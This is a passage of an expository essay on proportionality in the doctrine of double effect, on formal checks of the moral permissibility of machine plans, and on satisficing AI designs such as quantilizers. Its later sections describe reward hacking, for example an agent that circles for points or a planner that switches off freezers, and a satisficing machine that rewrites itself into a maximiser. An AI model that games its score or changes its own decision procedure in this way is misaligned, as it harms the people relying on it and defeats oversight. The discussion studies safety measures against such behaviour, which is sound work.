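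Prescribing a drug is not wrong in itself. The doctor does not want the side effects, and they do nothing to cure the patient. Prescribing any of the three drugs therefore meets the doctrine's other conditions, so whether the doctrine permits it depends only on proportionality.

| Test | Drugs permitted |
|---|---|
| The good exceeds the harm | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The good is at least four times the harm | 2 |
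| The good exceeds the harm, and there is no less harmful way to the same good | 2 and 3 |
| No alternative has a higher net value (optimising) | 3 |

The net-good reading permits drug 1, although drug 2 would do the patient just as much good and spare her 25 units of harm. Adding the least-harm clause excludes drug 1 but not drug 3, because neither of the other drugs can do 140 units of good. An optimiser requires drug 3, which is five units better overall than drug 2 but has eight times the side effects.

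The margin reading excludes drug 1 only if the margin is high enough. With a required ratio of three to one, all three drugs pass. With four to one, drug 1 fails, but it would also fail if it were the only treatment available and the patient badly needed it. A margin limits how much harm the doctor may cause for a given benefit, but it does not distinguish harm she could have avoided from harm she could not.

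### When the alternatives do different amounts of good

The least-harm clause also has a loophole. Suppose drug 1 did 101 units of good instead of 100. Drug 2 would no longer achieve the same good, so the clause would permit drug 1, even though it does 25 more units of harm for one more unit of good.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, discusses the same problem in self-defence. A defender might have to choose between disarming an attacker, which has an 85% chance of stopping her and will break her rib, and killing her, which has a 90% chance. A rule that fixes the required chance of success at 90% permits the killing. Lazar instead proposes comparing the options in pairs. An option fails if its extra protection over a less harmful option does not justify its extra harm.

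This test closes the loophole when we apply it to the drugs and weight good and harm equally. The altered drug 1 fails because one unit of good does not justify 25 of harm. Drug 2 passes, and so does drug 3, which does 40 more units of good than drug 2 and only 35 more of harm. If the doctor may also do nothing, the test includes the net-good condition, because each drug is then compared with no treatment and must do enough good to justify all of its harm.

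Lazar's test is less strict than optimising because it applies only to extra harm. A defender who gives up some of his own protection to spare the attacker does not have to justify that choice. This leniency is harder to accept when the agent acts for someone else. If there were a fourth drug that did 1,000 units of good and 6 of harm, the test would still let the doctor prescribe drug 2, which would do the patient 900 fewer units of good. Mulgan made much the same complaint about Achilles, who stopped short of helping everyone he could.

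McMahan takes a stricter view of necessity. Leaving aside the burden on the agent, he thinks she must choose the morally best of the proportionate ways to defend people. If we extend this to medicine and weigh good and harm equally, only drug 3 is acceptable, or the fourth drug if there is one. But many people who accept the doctrine think harm should count for more than benefit. If each unit of harm counts one and a half times, drug 2 is worth 92.5 and drug 3 only 80, so drug 2 is the best of the original three.

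### What agents must give up to reduce harm

So far the doctor could reduce the side effects without any sacrifice of her own. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people must not only avoid intending the harm but also try to reduce it, even when this requires sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that they must be willing to accept additional risk or forgo some benefit.

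Hurka considers a case of this kind from the Kosovo war, in which NATO pilots flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire. Their bombing was less accurate from that height, which put civilians at greater risk. Hurka tentatively gives the lives of a nation's own soldiers and those of enemy civilians about equal weight. He finds it hard to believe that occasionally flying lower, especially when pilots had to identify targets by eye, would have caused more deaths among NATO forces than it prevented among civilians.

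Walzer also thinks there must be a limit to his demand. An army need not sacrifice hundreds of soldiers, or spend billions of dollars, to save a few enemy civilians. His demand therefore raises the same question as the demandingness objection, namely how much the agent must give up. A least-harm clause avoids that question only when the agent gives up nothing by choosing the less harmful option.

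### Can the other conditions make up for a weak clause?

Someone who prefers the simple net-good reading can argue that the doctrine does not need anything stronger:

1. The conditions on the act, intention and means already forbid the worst acts.
2. The acts that remain cause harm only as a side effect.
3. So the proportionality condition only has to exclude acts that do more harm than good.

The argument partly answers the counterexamples to satisficing. If Mary shoots Bob so that his body will stop the trolley, she uses him as a means, and the doctrine forbids it even though she saves more lives than she takes. A critic may object that she needs only Bob's body on the track, and that his death is a side effect. This is known as the problem of closeness. The philosopher Warren Quinn answered that it is harder to justify harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans, whether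 or not the harm itself is useful. His version covers Bob's case, but it does not always forbid such harm.

Even if the other conditions do exclude the worst acts, the conclusion does not follow. Those conditions concern the kind of act and how the harm comes about, and two acts can be alike in both respects but differ greatly in how much harm they cause. Suppose an air force can destroy a munitions factory by day or by night. Either raid will save 1,000 lives. The day raid will kill 100 people who live nearby, while the night raid will kill no one because the area is empty then. In both raids the pilots intend only to destroy the factory, and neither raid's success depends on anyone's death. The day raid saves ten times as many people as it kills, which meets even a required margin of five to one, but the air force could avoid all 100 deaths by attacking at night.

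A commander might choose the day raid because he prefers to have his evenings free, not because he wants those people dead, so a defender of the weak clause can't rely on the condition on intention to exclude it. Similarly, a doctor might prescribe drug 1 because it is on the nearer shelf. Neither of them aims at the harm, but they don't care enough to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that agents who regret causing harm will tend to minimise it. This is a good reason to explicitly require people to minimise harm rather than assume that everyone would feel that regret. Customary humanitarian law does so by requiring armies to take all feasible precautions and, unless circumstances prevent it, to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them.

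A better reply is that Mangan's wording excludes these choices. He required a grave reason for permitting the bad effect, and destroying the factory is no reason to permit deaths that are not needed to destroy it. Gury's explanation supports this interpretation. But this reply defends the traditional doctrine by giving up the net-good reading, since one can no longer judge the day raid without comparing it with the night raid.

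Adding up the effects of a whole course of action makes the weak clause even more permissive. Suppose the doctor prescribes drug 2 and then pours the leftover chemicals down the sink, which does 40 units of harm to people downstream. She does not intend this harm or use it to treat the patient. Together, her actions do 100 units of good and 45 of harm, so they easily satisfy the clause, although she could have treated the patient just as well and put the chemicals in the waste bin.

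## Checking a machine's plan against each standard

A planner is software that searches for a plan, a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns several ethical principles into exact tests that a computer can apply to a plan. The utilitarian test requires the plan to produce the best outcome the machine can achieve. The double-effect test requires only that the outcome contain more good than bad and that the plan meet the doctrine's other conditions.

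### States, actions and utilities

Their model describes the world with variables that each have a finite number of possible values. A fact pairs a variable with one value, such as "the lever is on the left". A state gives every variable a value. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the machine can perform it, and effects, the facts it brings about. Other events, such as a tram rolling forward, happen by themselves at fixed times. The goal is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that the machine can perform from the starting state to reach a state where every goal fact holds.

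A utility function assigns each fact a number, which is positive for good facts, negative for bad ones and zero for the rest. The utility of a state is the sum over all the facts that hold in it:

u(s) = u(f₁) + u(f₂) + … + u(fₙ)

The value of a plan is the utility of its final state. The utility function also assigns a number to each action, so that a modeller can mark pushing somebody as bad in itself, but these numbers do not count towards the plan's value.

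Only the final state counts, so temporary harm can go uncounted. If a robot locks someone in a room for an hour and then opens the door, the final state may be the same as if the person had never been locked in. To count the hour, the modeller must add a fact such as "someone was locked in", which stays true once it becomes true. Lindner and colleagues leave this to the modeller.

Each standard applies to the whole plan because a good plan can contain a step that lowers utility. Suppose a robot must break a window to rescue someone from a burning house. Breaking the window lowers utility by 2 and the rescue raises it by 100, so the whole plan raises utility by 98.

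Judging one step at a time can also make a machine accept too much. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, describe a simulated rescue vehicle that scores a state by adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, then subtracting 100 for each death and further points for time and exposure to hazards. On its way to rescue John, as the user instructed, the vehicle comes near another victim, Sheila. The version they call utilitarian detours whenever the state after picking up the new victim would score higher than the current one. If the detour loses 15 points for time and hazards, picking up Sheila raises the score by 50 − 15 = 35, so the vehicle goes to her, and John dies when his deadline passes.

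This agent applies a net-good standard, comparing the outcome with the state before the act, and looks no further ahead than the pick-up. It does not optimise, despite its name. A version that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call dutiful first checks whether the detour would leave enough time to rescue John. It skips the detour, rescues John, and then picks up a third victim, Max.

### The two tests in the trolley cases

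The tests differ in what they compare the final state with:

- The utilitarian test permits a plan exactly when u(final state) ≥ u(s) for every state s that the machine could reach.
- The fifth condition of double effect requires that u(final state) > 0.

The utilitarian test covers every reachable state, including those in which the machine fails to achieve its goal. It can therefore rule out every plan that achieves the goal, so a machine with a harmful task may have to abandon it.

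As worded, the fifth condition requires the good consequences to "sufficiently outweigh" the bad ones. The workshop version, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), instead requires "proportionally grave reasons". Both versions use the same formula, which contains no margin and no comparison with other plans, so the condition amounts to the net-good reading of proportionality. The other four conditions are the familiar ones on the act, intention and means. The goal facts represent what the machine intends, and at least one must be good and none may be bad.

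In the switch version of the trolley problem, a tram will kill five men unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The goal is for the five to survive.

| Plan | The one man | The five men | Utility of final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | dead, −1 | alive, +5 | 4 |
| Do nothing | alive, +1 | dead, −5 | −4 |

Pulling the lever leads to the best reachable state, so the utilitarian test permits it and forbids doing nothing. Double effect also permits it, because the result has a utility above zero, pulling a lever is not bad in itself, and the one man's death does not help to save the five.

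In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge and onto the track. The sums are again 4 and −4, so pushing him passes the utilitarian test and meets the fifth condition. It fails two other conditions, because the modeller has given pushing a value of −1 and because the man's death is a means to the goal. The checker shows that the death is a means by deleting the effect "the man is dead on the track" and running the plan again. The five men then die, so the harm was necessary for the goal.

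That verdict depends on how the modeller describes the facts. Suppose one variable records where the man is and another records whether he is alive. The checker can then delete his death and leave his body on the track, where it still stops the tram. His death no longer counts as a means, and only the −1 attached to pushing makes the plan impermissible. This is the problem of closeness, which a formal definition does not remove.

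### An unrelated harm

Now suppose something bad, worth −10, has happened elsewhere and the bystander can't change it, so every state she could reach includes this harm.

| Plan | Original utility | With an unrelated −10 | With an unrelated +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 4 | −6 | 14 |
| Do nothing | −4 | −14 | 6 |
| Difference | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the unrelated harm is included, pulling leads to a total value of −6 and fails the fifth condition, although it still saves five people and kills one. The utilitarian test still permits it, because −6 is better than −14. The flood example raised the same difficulty for anyone who applies the net-good standard to total value.

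An unrelated good is more dangerous, because it can make the test approve a terrible plan. If we swap the victims, the tram is heading for one man and pulling the lever would send it towards five. Pulling it is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so it fails the fifth condition. Adding an unrelated good of 10 raises the total to 6. Pulling the lever is still neutral in itself, the goal of saving the man is good, and the five deaths are only a side effect. All five conditions now hold, so the unrelated good makes the test permit killing five people to save one.

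The choice of scale can cause the same trouble without any unrelated event. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, discuss Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In their example each death is worth −10 and survival is worth 0. If Hal takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The expected utility is

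(0.6 × 0) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.1 × −20) = −5

If he waits two hours for his regular delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving, so the expected utility is 0.84 × −10 = −8.4. Taking the insulin is better by 3.4, but neither option is above zero. No option could be, because even an outcome in which everyone survives is worth zero on this scale. If we keep the same people and probabilities but count each survival as +10 instead of zero, taking the insulin is worth 10 and waiting is worth 3.2, so both pass.

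### Comparing with the empty plan

An obvious repair is to compare the plan with the empty plan, in which the machine does nothing and events take their course. The condition becomes

u(final state) − u(final state of the empty plan) > 0

This is the inaction baseline from the discussion of the net-good standard. Anything that is the same in both states cancels out, so pulling the lever to save five people gets a score of 8 in every column of the table. Pulling it to kill five and save one gets −8 and fails, however well the rest of the world is doing. On either scale, this condition allows Hal to take the insulin. The repair also takes little extra computation, since the checker only has to run one more simulation.

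The repair does not make the condition depend on whether a better plan is available. Suppose the bystander can also apply a brake that stops the tram before it reaches anyone. Braking leads to a state worth 1 + 5 = 6. Pulling the lever is still 8 units better than doing nothing, and the one man's death is still a side effect, so the repaired doctrine permits pulling it. The utilitarian test forbids this because braking leads to a better state.

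The empty plan is also a poor baseline for a machine that is already doing something dangerous. If a self-driving car is travelling at speed towards ten pedestrians, the empty plan leaves the steering and brakes alone. Swerving into a cyclist then kills nine fewer people than the baseline, even if the car had time to stop. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI system's decision relative to a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome. For the car, that baseline could be braking, and swerving would then count as harmful. But whoever chooses this baseline must know that braking was possible, so the checker can no longer ignore the alternatives.

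### Other programs for double effect

Two earlier systems handle the unrelated harm without this repair because they count only what the action changes. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that judges single actions rather than plans. Its fifth condition adds up the consequences the action caused, meaning those that would not have occurred without it. For pulling the lever, these are one death (−1) and five averted deaths (+5), which sum to 4. An unrelated harm of −10 would have occurred anyway, so it is not counted.

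HERA handles inaction less well. In its model, refraining has no direct consequences, and a table of verdicts in the paper lists the double-effect principle as not applicable to refraining. But elsewhere the paper says the principle permits the bystander to refrain.

HERA's definition of causing also has a surprising result in the case of an overloaded boat. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, the other three will survive. If they don't, the boat will sink and all four will drown. Since the biggest person will die in either case, throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death, so HERA's double-effect test permits it. Permitting it makes sense as an assessment of net good, since three people live who would otherwise have died, but it is stranger to say that throwing him overboard did not cause his death.

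Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, require an action's total utility to exceed a positive threshold, γ (gamma). To calculate the total, they add the utilities of the facts that the action starts and subtract those of the facts it ends, for each moment up to a chosen time limit. In their trolley simulations, two people are on the main track and one is on the side track. Each death is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.5.

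Read literally, the formula counts no benefit from a rescue. Switching the tram makes it true that one person is dead, but it does not make it false that the other two are dead, because they never die. The total is therefore negative, and the rescue fails. However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the action. If we compare the two runs, switching eventually leaves one person dead instead of two, a gain of at least 1. This is above 0.5, which agrees with their verdict that switching is permissible.

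A higher γ would rule out trivial gains, but it could not express McMahan's suggestion that an agent must save about five people for each bystander killed. Killing one to save five and killing six to save ten both have a net gain of four lives, so any fixed γ rules out both or neither.

Both programs also need information about what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Intentions are easier to identify in a planner because the user states its goal explicitly.

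### How much computation each test needs

Lindner and colleagues proved that their tests differ greatly in difficulty. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the work grows, in the worst case, with the length of the problem's description. A test runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Computer scientists usually regard such tests as manageable.

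| Test of a given plan | What the checker must do | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth condition alone | Add up the facts in the final state | Polynomial time |
| All five double-effect conditions | Also rule out every way in which a harm could be a means | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian test | Rule out every better state within reach | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For double effect, a critic can show that a plan uses harm as a means by naming the harm and the effects to delete, and then running one simulation to confirm it. To show that the plan does not use harm as a means, however, the checker may have to try every combination of effects.

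Deleting effects one at a time can miss an effect that the plan needs. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, the room stays lit when the effect of either is deleted. Only deleting both reveals that light was needed to see an object. Deleting every occurrence of an effect at once can also miss a dependence. If the plan presses a switch twice, ignoring both presses leaves the lamp as it was, while ignoring one changes it. A harmful effect that occurs 30 times in a plan can be deleted in more than a billion different combinations.

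PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The utilitarian test belongs in this class because a few dozen variables can describe an enormous number of states. Forty on/off variables describe over a trillion, and the shortest route to a better state may pass through a large share of them, so a critic who says that a better plan exists may be unable to write it down. A computer can still search for one without much memory, because it needs to store only the current state and the number of steps taken.

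A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for problems that are complete for co-NP or PSPACE. PSPACE includes everything in co-NP and is probably larger.

The difficulty comes from the compact description. If all the reachable outcomes are already listed, as in the running example with six options, a computer can find the best one by reading down the list. Limiting the length of plans also makes the test easier. If only alternatives of at most a hundred steps are relevant, a better plan is itself a short proof that the machine's plan is impermissible, so the utilitarian test is in co-NP.

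### Hiding a puzzle behind a better outcome

To prove that the utilitarian test is so hard, Lindner and colleagues start from the known result that deciding whether a planning task has any solution is PSPACE-complete. They show that anyone who could quickly check whether a plan is optimal could also quickly decide whether a task has a solution. The argument works for any planning task, such as a sliding-block puzzle.

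1. Add two lamps to the puzzle, both off at the start. Each is worth 1 when lit, and nothing else has any value.
2. Add a button that lights the first lamp and works at any time.
3. Add a second button that lights the second lamp but works only once the puzzle is solved.
4. Make lighting the first lamp the machine's goal, and ask whether the plan "press the first button" is permissible.

The plan ends in a state worth 1. If the puzzle has a solution, the machine could solve it and light both lamps, for a total of 2, so the plan is impermissible. If the puzzle has no solution, the machine can't do better than 1, so the plan is permissible. The utilitarian test therefore gives the right answer only if it determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

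Lindner and colleagues do not consider satisficers, but their proof extends to comparative thresholds if the second lamp is worth 99 instead of 1. If the puzzle has no solution, pressing the first button is the best the machine can do, so that plan passes any comparative test. If the puzzle has a solution, the best reachable state is worth 100 and the plan is worth 1, so it fails any reasonable requirement to come close to the best, whether closeness is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the threshold is more lenient, making the second lamp more valuable ensures that the plan still fails. Comparative satisficing therefore saves no computation in the worst case.

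An absolute threshold is much easier to check, because the machine only has to add up the value of the final state and see whether it reaches, for example, 50. But Bradley's version of the threshold rule also permits an act that falls short when no alternative is better. In the original puzzle no state is worth more than 2, so the machine has to check whether any alternative is better, which is the utilitarian test.

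The least-harm reading of proportionality is just as hard to check. Suppose the first button produces a good worth 2 and a side effect worth −1, while the second produces the same good with no side effect. Pressing the first is the least harmful way to achieve that good only if the puzzle has no solution. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a principle they name after Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics is also PSPACE-complete. That principle lets a plan end with a harm only if no other plan could have avoided it. The net-good clause takes little computation to check because checking it doesn't require comparing the plan with others.

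The machine must also find a plan before it can check it against a fixed threshold. If the second lamp is worth 50 and nothing else has any value, a machine that must reach a threshold of 50 has to solve the puzzle first. Finding an acceptable plan can therefore be as hard as deciding whether a plan is the best, even when checking it takes only addition.

These results concern the worst case. If the usual beliefs about these complexity classes are correct, no general method can be fast on every task. But many real tasks are far easier, and a planner may quickly find a better plan or show that none exists.

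### Satisficing planners and near-optimal plans

Computer scientists use "satisficing" in a different sense. A satisficing planner returns any plan that reaches the goal, while an optimal planner returns the plan that minimises a chosen quantity, such as the number of actions, time or fuel. Neither definition involves moral value. In the trolley case with a brake, pulling the lever and braking would each save the five men in one action. An optimal planner that counts only actions would rank the two plans equally, even though pulling the lever kills someone.

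The satisficing planner resembles Simon's satisficer, with the goal as its aspiration level. Other planners fall between satisficing and optimising, guaranteeing a plan close to the best. Their method is relevant to Pettit's charge that a comparative satisficer must find the best option before settling for less.

The standard search method, A*, keeps a list of partial plans. For each one, g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The program repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest g + h. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan that the program selects is the cheapest. Weighted A* instead uses g + w × h, where w is a number greater than 1. This favours partial plans that seem close to the goal, which often makes the search much faster. The plan it returns costs at most w times as much as the cheapest one, for the following reason:

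1. Let C be the cost of the cheapest plan. Until the search ends, the list always contains some opening part of that plan, reached at its lowest cost. For this part, g + h is at most C, because h never overestimates.
2. Its score, g + w × h, is at most w × (g + h), and so at most w × C.
3. A complete plan has no cost still to come, so its score is simply its cost. The program always selects the lowest score, so a complete plan that it selects costs at most w × C.

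Suppose w is 1.5 and the program returns a plan that costs 120. The cheapest plan, though unknown, must then cost at least 120/1.5 = 80. The program can often give a tighter bound. If the lowest g + h left on the list is 110, no plan costs less than 110, so the returned plan costs at most about 9% more than the cheapest.

So a comparative satisficer needs only an upper bound on the best option's value, which can be much easier to find than the option itself. The same idea works for moral utility. In the switch case, no state can be worth more than 6, the value of all six men surviving. Pulling the lever is worth 4, so it is within 2 units of the best, whatever other actions are available. A satisficer who allows a shortfall of 2 can approve it without searching for alternatives.

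This only partly answers Pettit. A satisficer who allows a shortfall of 1 must find out whether the machine could save everyone, and she cannot learn this from the bound of 6. In the lamp puzzle, the bound is the value of both lamps, which does not show whether the machine can light the second. Bounds save work on many tasks, but no bound that is always quick to calculate can settle every case, unless PSPACE problems are easier than most computer scientists believe.

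A moral penalty can also remove the guarantee. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, adds a term to the A* score for each harm that the machine could have avoided by skipping some of its actions. This penalty steers the search away from harmful partial plans. The program cannot discard those plans outright, because a later action may undo the harm, so it checks each complete plan separately before accepting it. Benninger calls the search "only satisficing, not optimal", because the penalty can make it miss the lowest-cost permissible plan if that plan causes a temporary harm. The accepted plan may therefore not have the lowest cost, but it must still pass the do-no-harm test in full.

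### Chance, language models and learned behaviour

The Freiburg tests assume that the effects of each action are certain. Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption and also allow for disagreement between moral theories. For each possible outcome of an action, their program checks whether another action would have avoided the wrong and had a lower probability of it from the start. If so, the outcome is grounds for regret. The program chooses the action with the smallest chance of such regret, rather than simply maximising expected utility. In their illustration, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, since it knowingly took a reasonable risk. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. Because this method compares actions with one another, it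 needs no zero point, but it must examine the alternatives.

Someone also has to supply the moral values that a planner uses. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model drafts rules from principles such as privacy and beneficence. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system turns the ratings into action costs, and an ordinary planner then produces a plan, which the user sees next to the one it would have made without the rules. In tests of the underlying method with a now outdated open model, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Better models should raise that figure, but someone will still have to choose which standard to use. Action costs can show that one plan is worse than another without showing whether either does more good than harm, so a user who wants to apply the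 net-good standard must also supply a baseline.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) report in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that machine ethics is moving from logic-based methods to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This produces a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, and the only justification available for the agent's actions is that they maximised the reward. A simulator can run the policy, add up the results and compare them with those of doing nothing, so the net-good test is still easy to apply where the simulator is accurate. The utilitarian test is harder to apply because training usually produces a policy that scores well without proving that no other policy would score better.

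## Planners built to stop at enough

Philosophers who debate satisficing mostly assume that the agent's numbers are right. Slote's dying warrior, for example, knows that his family would be better off if he wished for more. A planner works from numbers that somebody wrote down or that it learned from examples, and some of them may be wrong. The plan with the highest score may therefore not be the best one, which gives the planner's designers a reason, absent from the moral debate, to have it stop short of the top score.

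### How maximising finds the mistakes in a score

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) lists programs that found such mistakes. One learned to maximise its points in a boat-racing game by going round in a small circle to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Others, evolved to walk as fast as possible, grew large legs and fell over. Engineers call it reward hacking when a program scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

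Suppose the manager of a laboratory building asks a planner to save energy. The score for each plan counts the energy saved but leaves out the biological samples in the freezers.

| Plan | How often caretakers choose it | Score | Harm the score omits | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the freezers | 1% | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Reschedule the heating | 9% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Dim the lights | 40% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
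| Close the blinds | 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The score is exactly right for three of the plans, which make up 99% of what caretakers do, so anyone who checked it against the caretakers' past decisions would probably trust it. But a planner that maximises the score chooses the only plan for which the score is wrong. This is not just bad luck, because a plan can reach the top of a ranking by being good or by being overrated, and a plan that sacrifices something the score ignores can often raise the score further.

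A score can mislead in this way even if it is informative on the whole. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model with three possible answers, whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The score mixes true value with an irrelevant feature, and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the worst answer first.

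One remedy is to correct the score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies automated judges that are right about typical answers but overrate a few rare ones. When experts corrected a judge using answers the model was already giving, further training still led to reward hacking. Correcting it on a wider sample, chosen to cover answers the model might give after training, reduced the problem. But designers can seldom be sure they have found every mistake, so some also limit how hard the machine maximises.

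An optimiser in ethics need not object, because the plan with the highest true value is to reschedule the heating, and a method that avoids the freezers has better consequences than one that maximises a faulty score. Like Simon's argument about the effort of searching, this supports satisficing as a way of choosing but not as a criterion of rightness.

### Taking any plan above a level

The simplest design is a threshold agent, which accepts any plan that scores at least, say, 50. Three plans pass, including switching off the freezers, and the threshold does not determine which one the agent carries out. This seems harmless in ethics, because a satisficer can leave the choice to a person with ordinary decency. In a machine, some other part of the program has to decide. If that part examines the highest-scoring plans first, the agent will switch off the freezers. If it picks among the acceptable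 plans at random, with equal probability, the agent will switch them off one time in three.

A designer might instead tell the machine to make success as likely as possible. Suppose the actual savings are uncertain, and the chance of saving at least 50 units is 99.9% with the freezers off, 97% with the heating rescheduled and 60% with the lights dimmed. The machine will again switch off the freezers. It is maximising expected utility with a new utility function, which gives 1 to every outcome that reaches the level and 0 to every other outcome. If p is the chance of reaching the level, then

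expected utility = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

Such a machine also has no natural stopping point, since it can raise 99.9% to 99.99% by adding backup measures and rechecking its results.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that stops once its expected score is high enough. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten, and need not keep counting them. But a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million has an expected value of ten, which also meets the target, so the agent may accept that gamble too.

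Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficing machine might rewrite itself as a maximiser. A maximiser can expect to score at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, so becoming one is an easy way to reach the target. A reader illustrated this with Sally, a satisficer on a game show who aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, which makes her expected total (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten, and her expected total will be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

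Sally could get the same result by deciding in advance to refuse the nine, but she would then already be choosing as a maximiser does. If she could reach her target without changing, she would be indifferent to whether she became a maximiser or built a separate one to do the work. "Want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong for many cases, but this indifference would still be dangerous in a powerful machine.

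### Sampling from a trusted distribution

The threshold agent would be safer if it chose among the three acceptable plans in the same proportions as the caretakers do. The caretakers choose one of these plans 50% of the time, and choose the one that switches off the freezers 1% of the time. The agent would therefore have a 2% chance of switching off the freezers, instead of one in three.

Jessica Taylor developed this idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, is called a quantilizer. It works as follows:

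1. Start with a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to perform it.
2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps only the freezer and heating plans, which caretakers choose 1% and 9% of the time. It therefore switches off the freezers 10% of the time and reschedules the heating 90% of the time.

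Taylor's guarantee follows from the last two steps. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and c(a) for the harm that the score omits. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total trusted probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. So for every action,

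Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Provided that c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all the actions:

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as the caretakers. Their expected harm is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so the limit is 50. The quantilizer reaches that limit because all the harm comes from the plan with the highest score.

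| q | Chance of switching off the freezers | Expected score | Expected harm | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the caretakers) | 1% | 33.2 | 5 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 56.4 | 10 | 46.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 82 | 50 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 84 | 100 | −16 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100 | 500 | −400 |

No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, it would break the guarantee whenever all the harm came from that action. Within that cap, a method gets the highest expected score by starting with the top-ranked action and giving each action as much probability as the cap allows until none is left, as a quantilizer does.

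### What the guarantee leaves out

The table also shows that a quantilizer can achieve less than a maximiser. If the freezers were empty and switching them off did no harm, a maximiser would achieve 100 units and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average 82. The loss can be much larger when people rarely succeed at a task. To find a plan that people would come up with one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the usual harm.

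The guarantee also depends on the quality of the trusted distribution and on the assumption that all hidden effects are harmful. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 100 every time. Carey proves that a guarantee is still possible if the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the demonstrations provides a guarantee.

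Long tasks cause another difficulty. Suppose a disaster happens only if the machine takes three unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. A person would cause the disaster one time in a million. A machine that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1 may take each one 10% of the time, which would make the disaster a thousand times more likely. If it quantilized whole three-step plans instead, the disaster would be at most ten times more likely than with a person.

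The trusted distribution does provide an answer to Armstrong. According to MIRI, a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under that distribution. If people would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do it at most one time in 100,000. This is better protection than a threshold agent has, but it would fail if building powerful maximisers became ordinary practice.

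Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. In each, the score differed from what the designer wanted. For example, a hopping robot received points for leaning forward, although its task was to keep moving without falling. Carey compared quantilizers with a program that imitated people's play and one that maximised the score.

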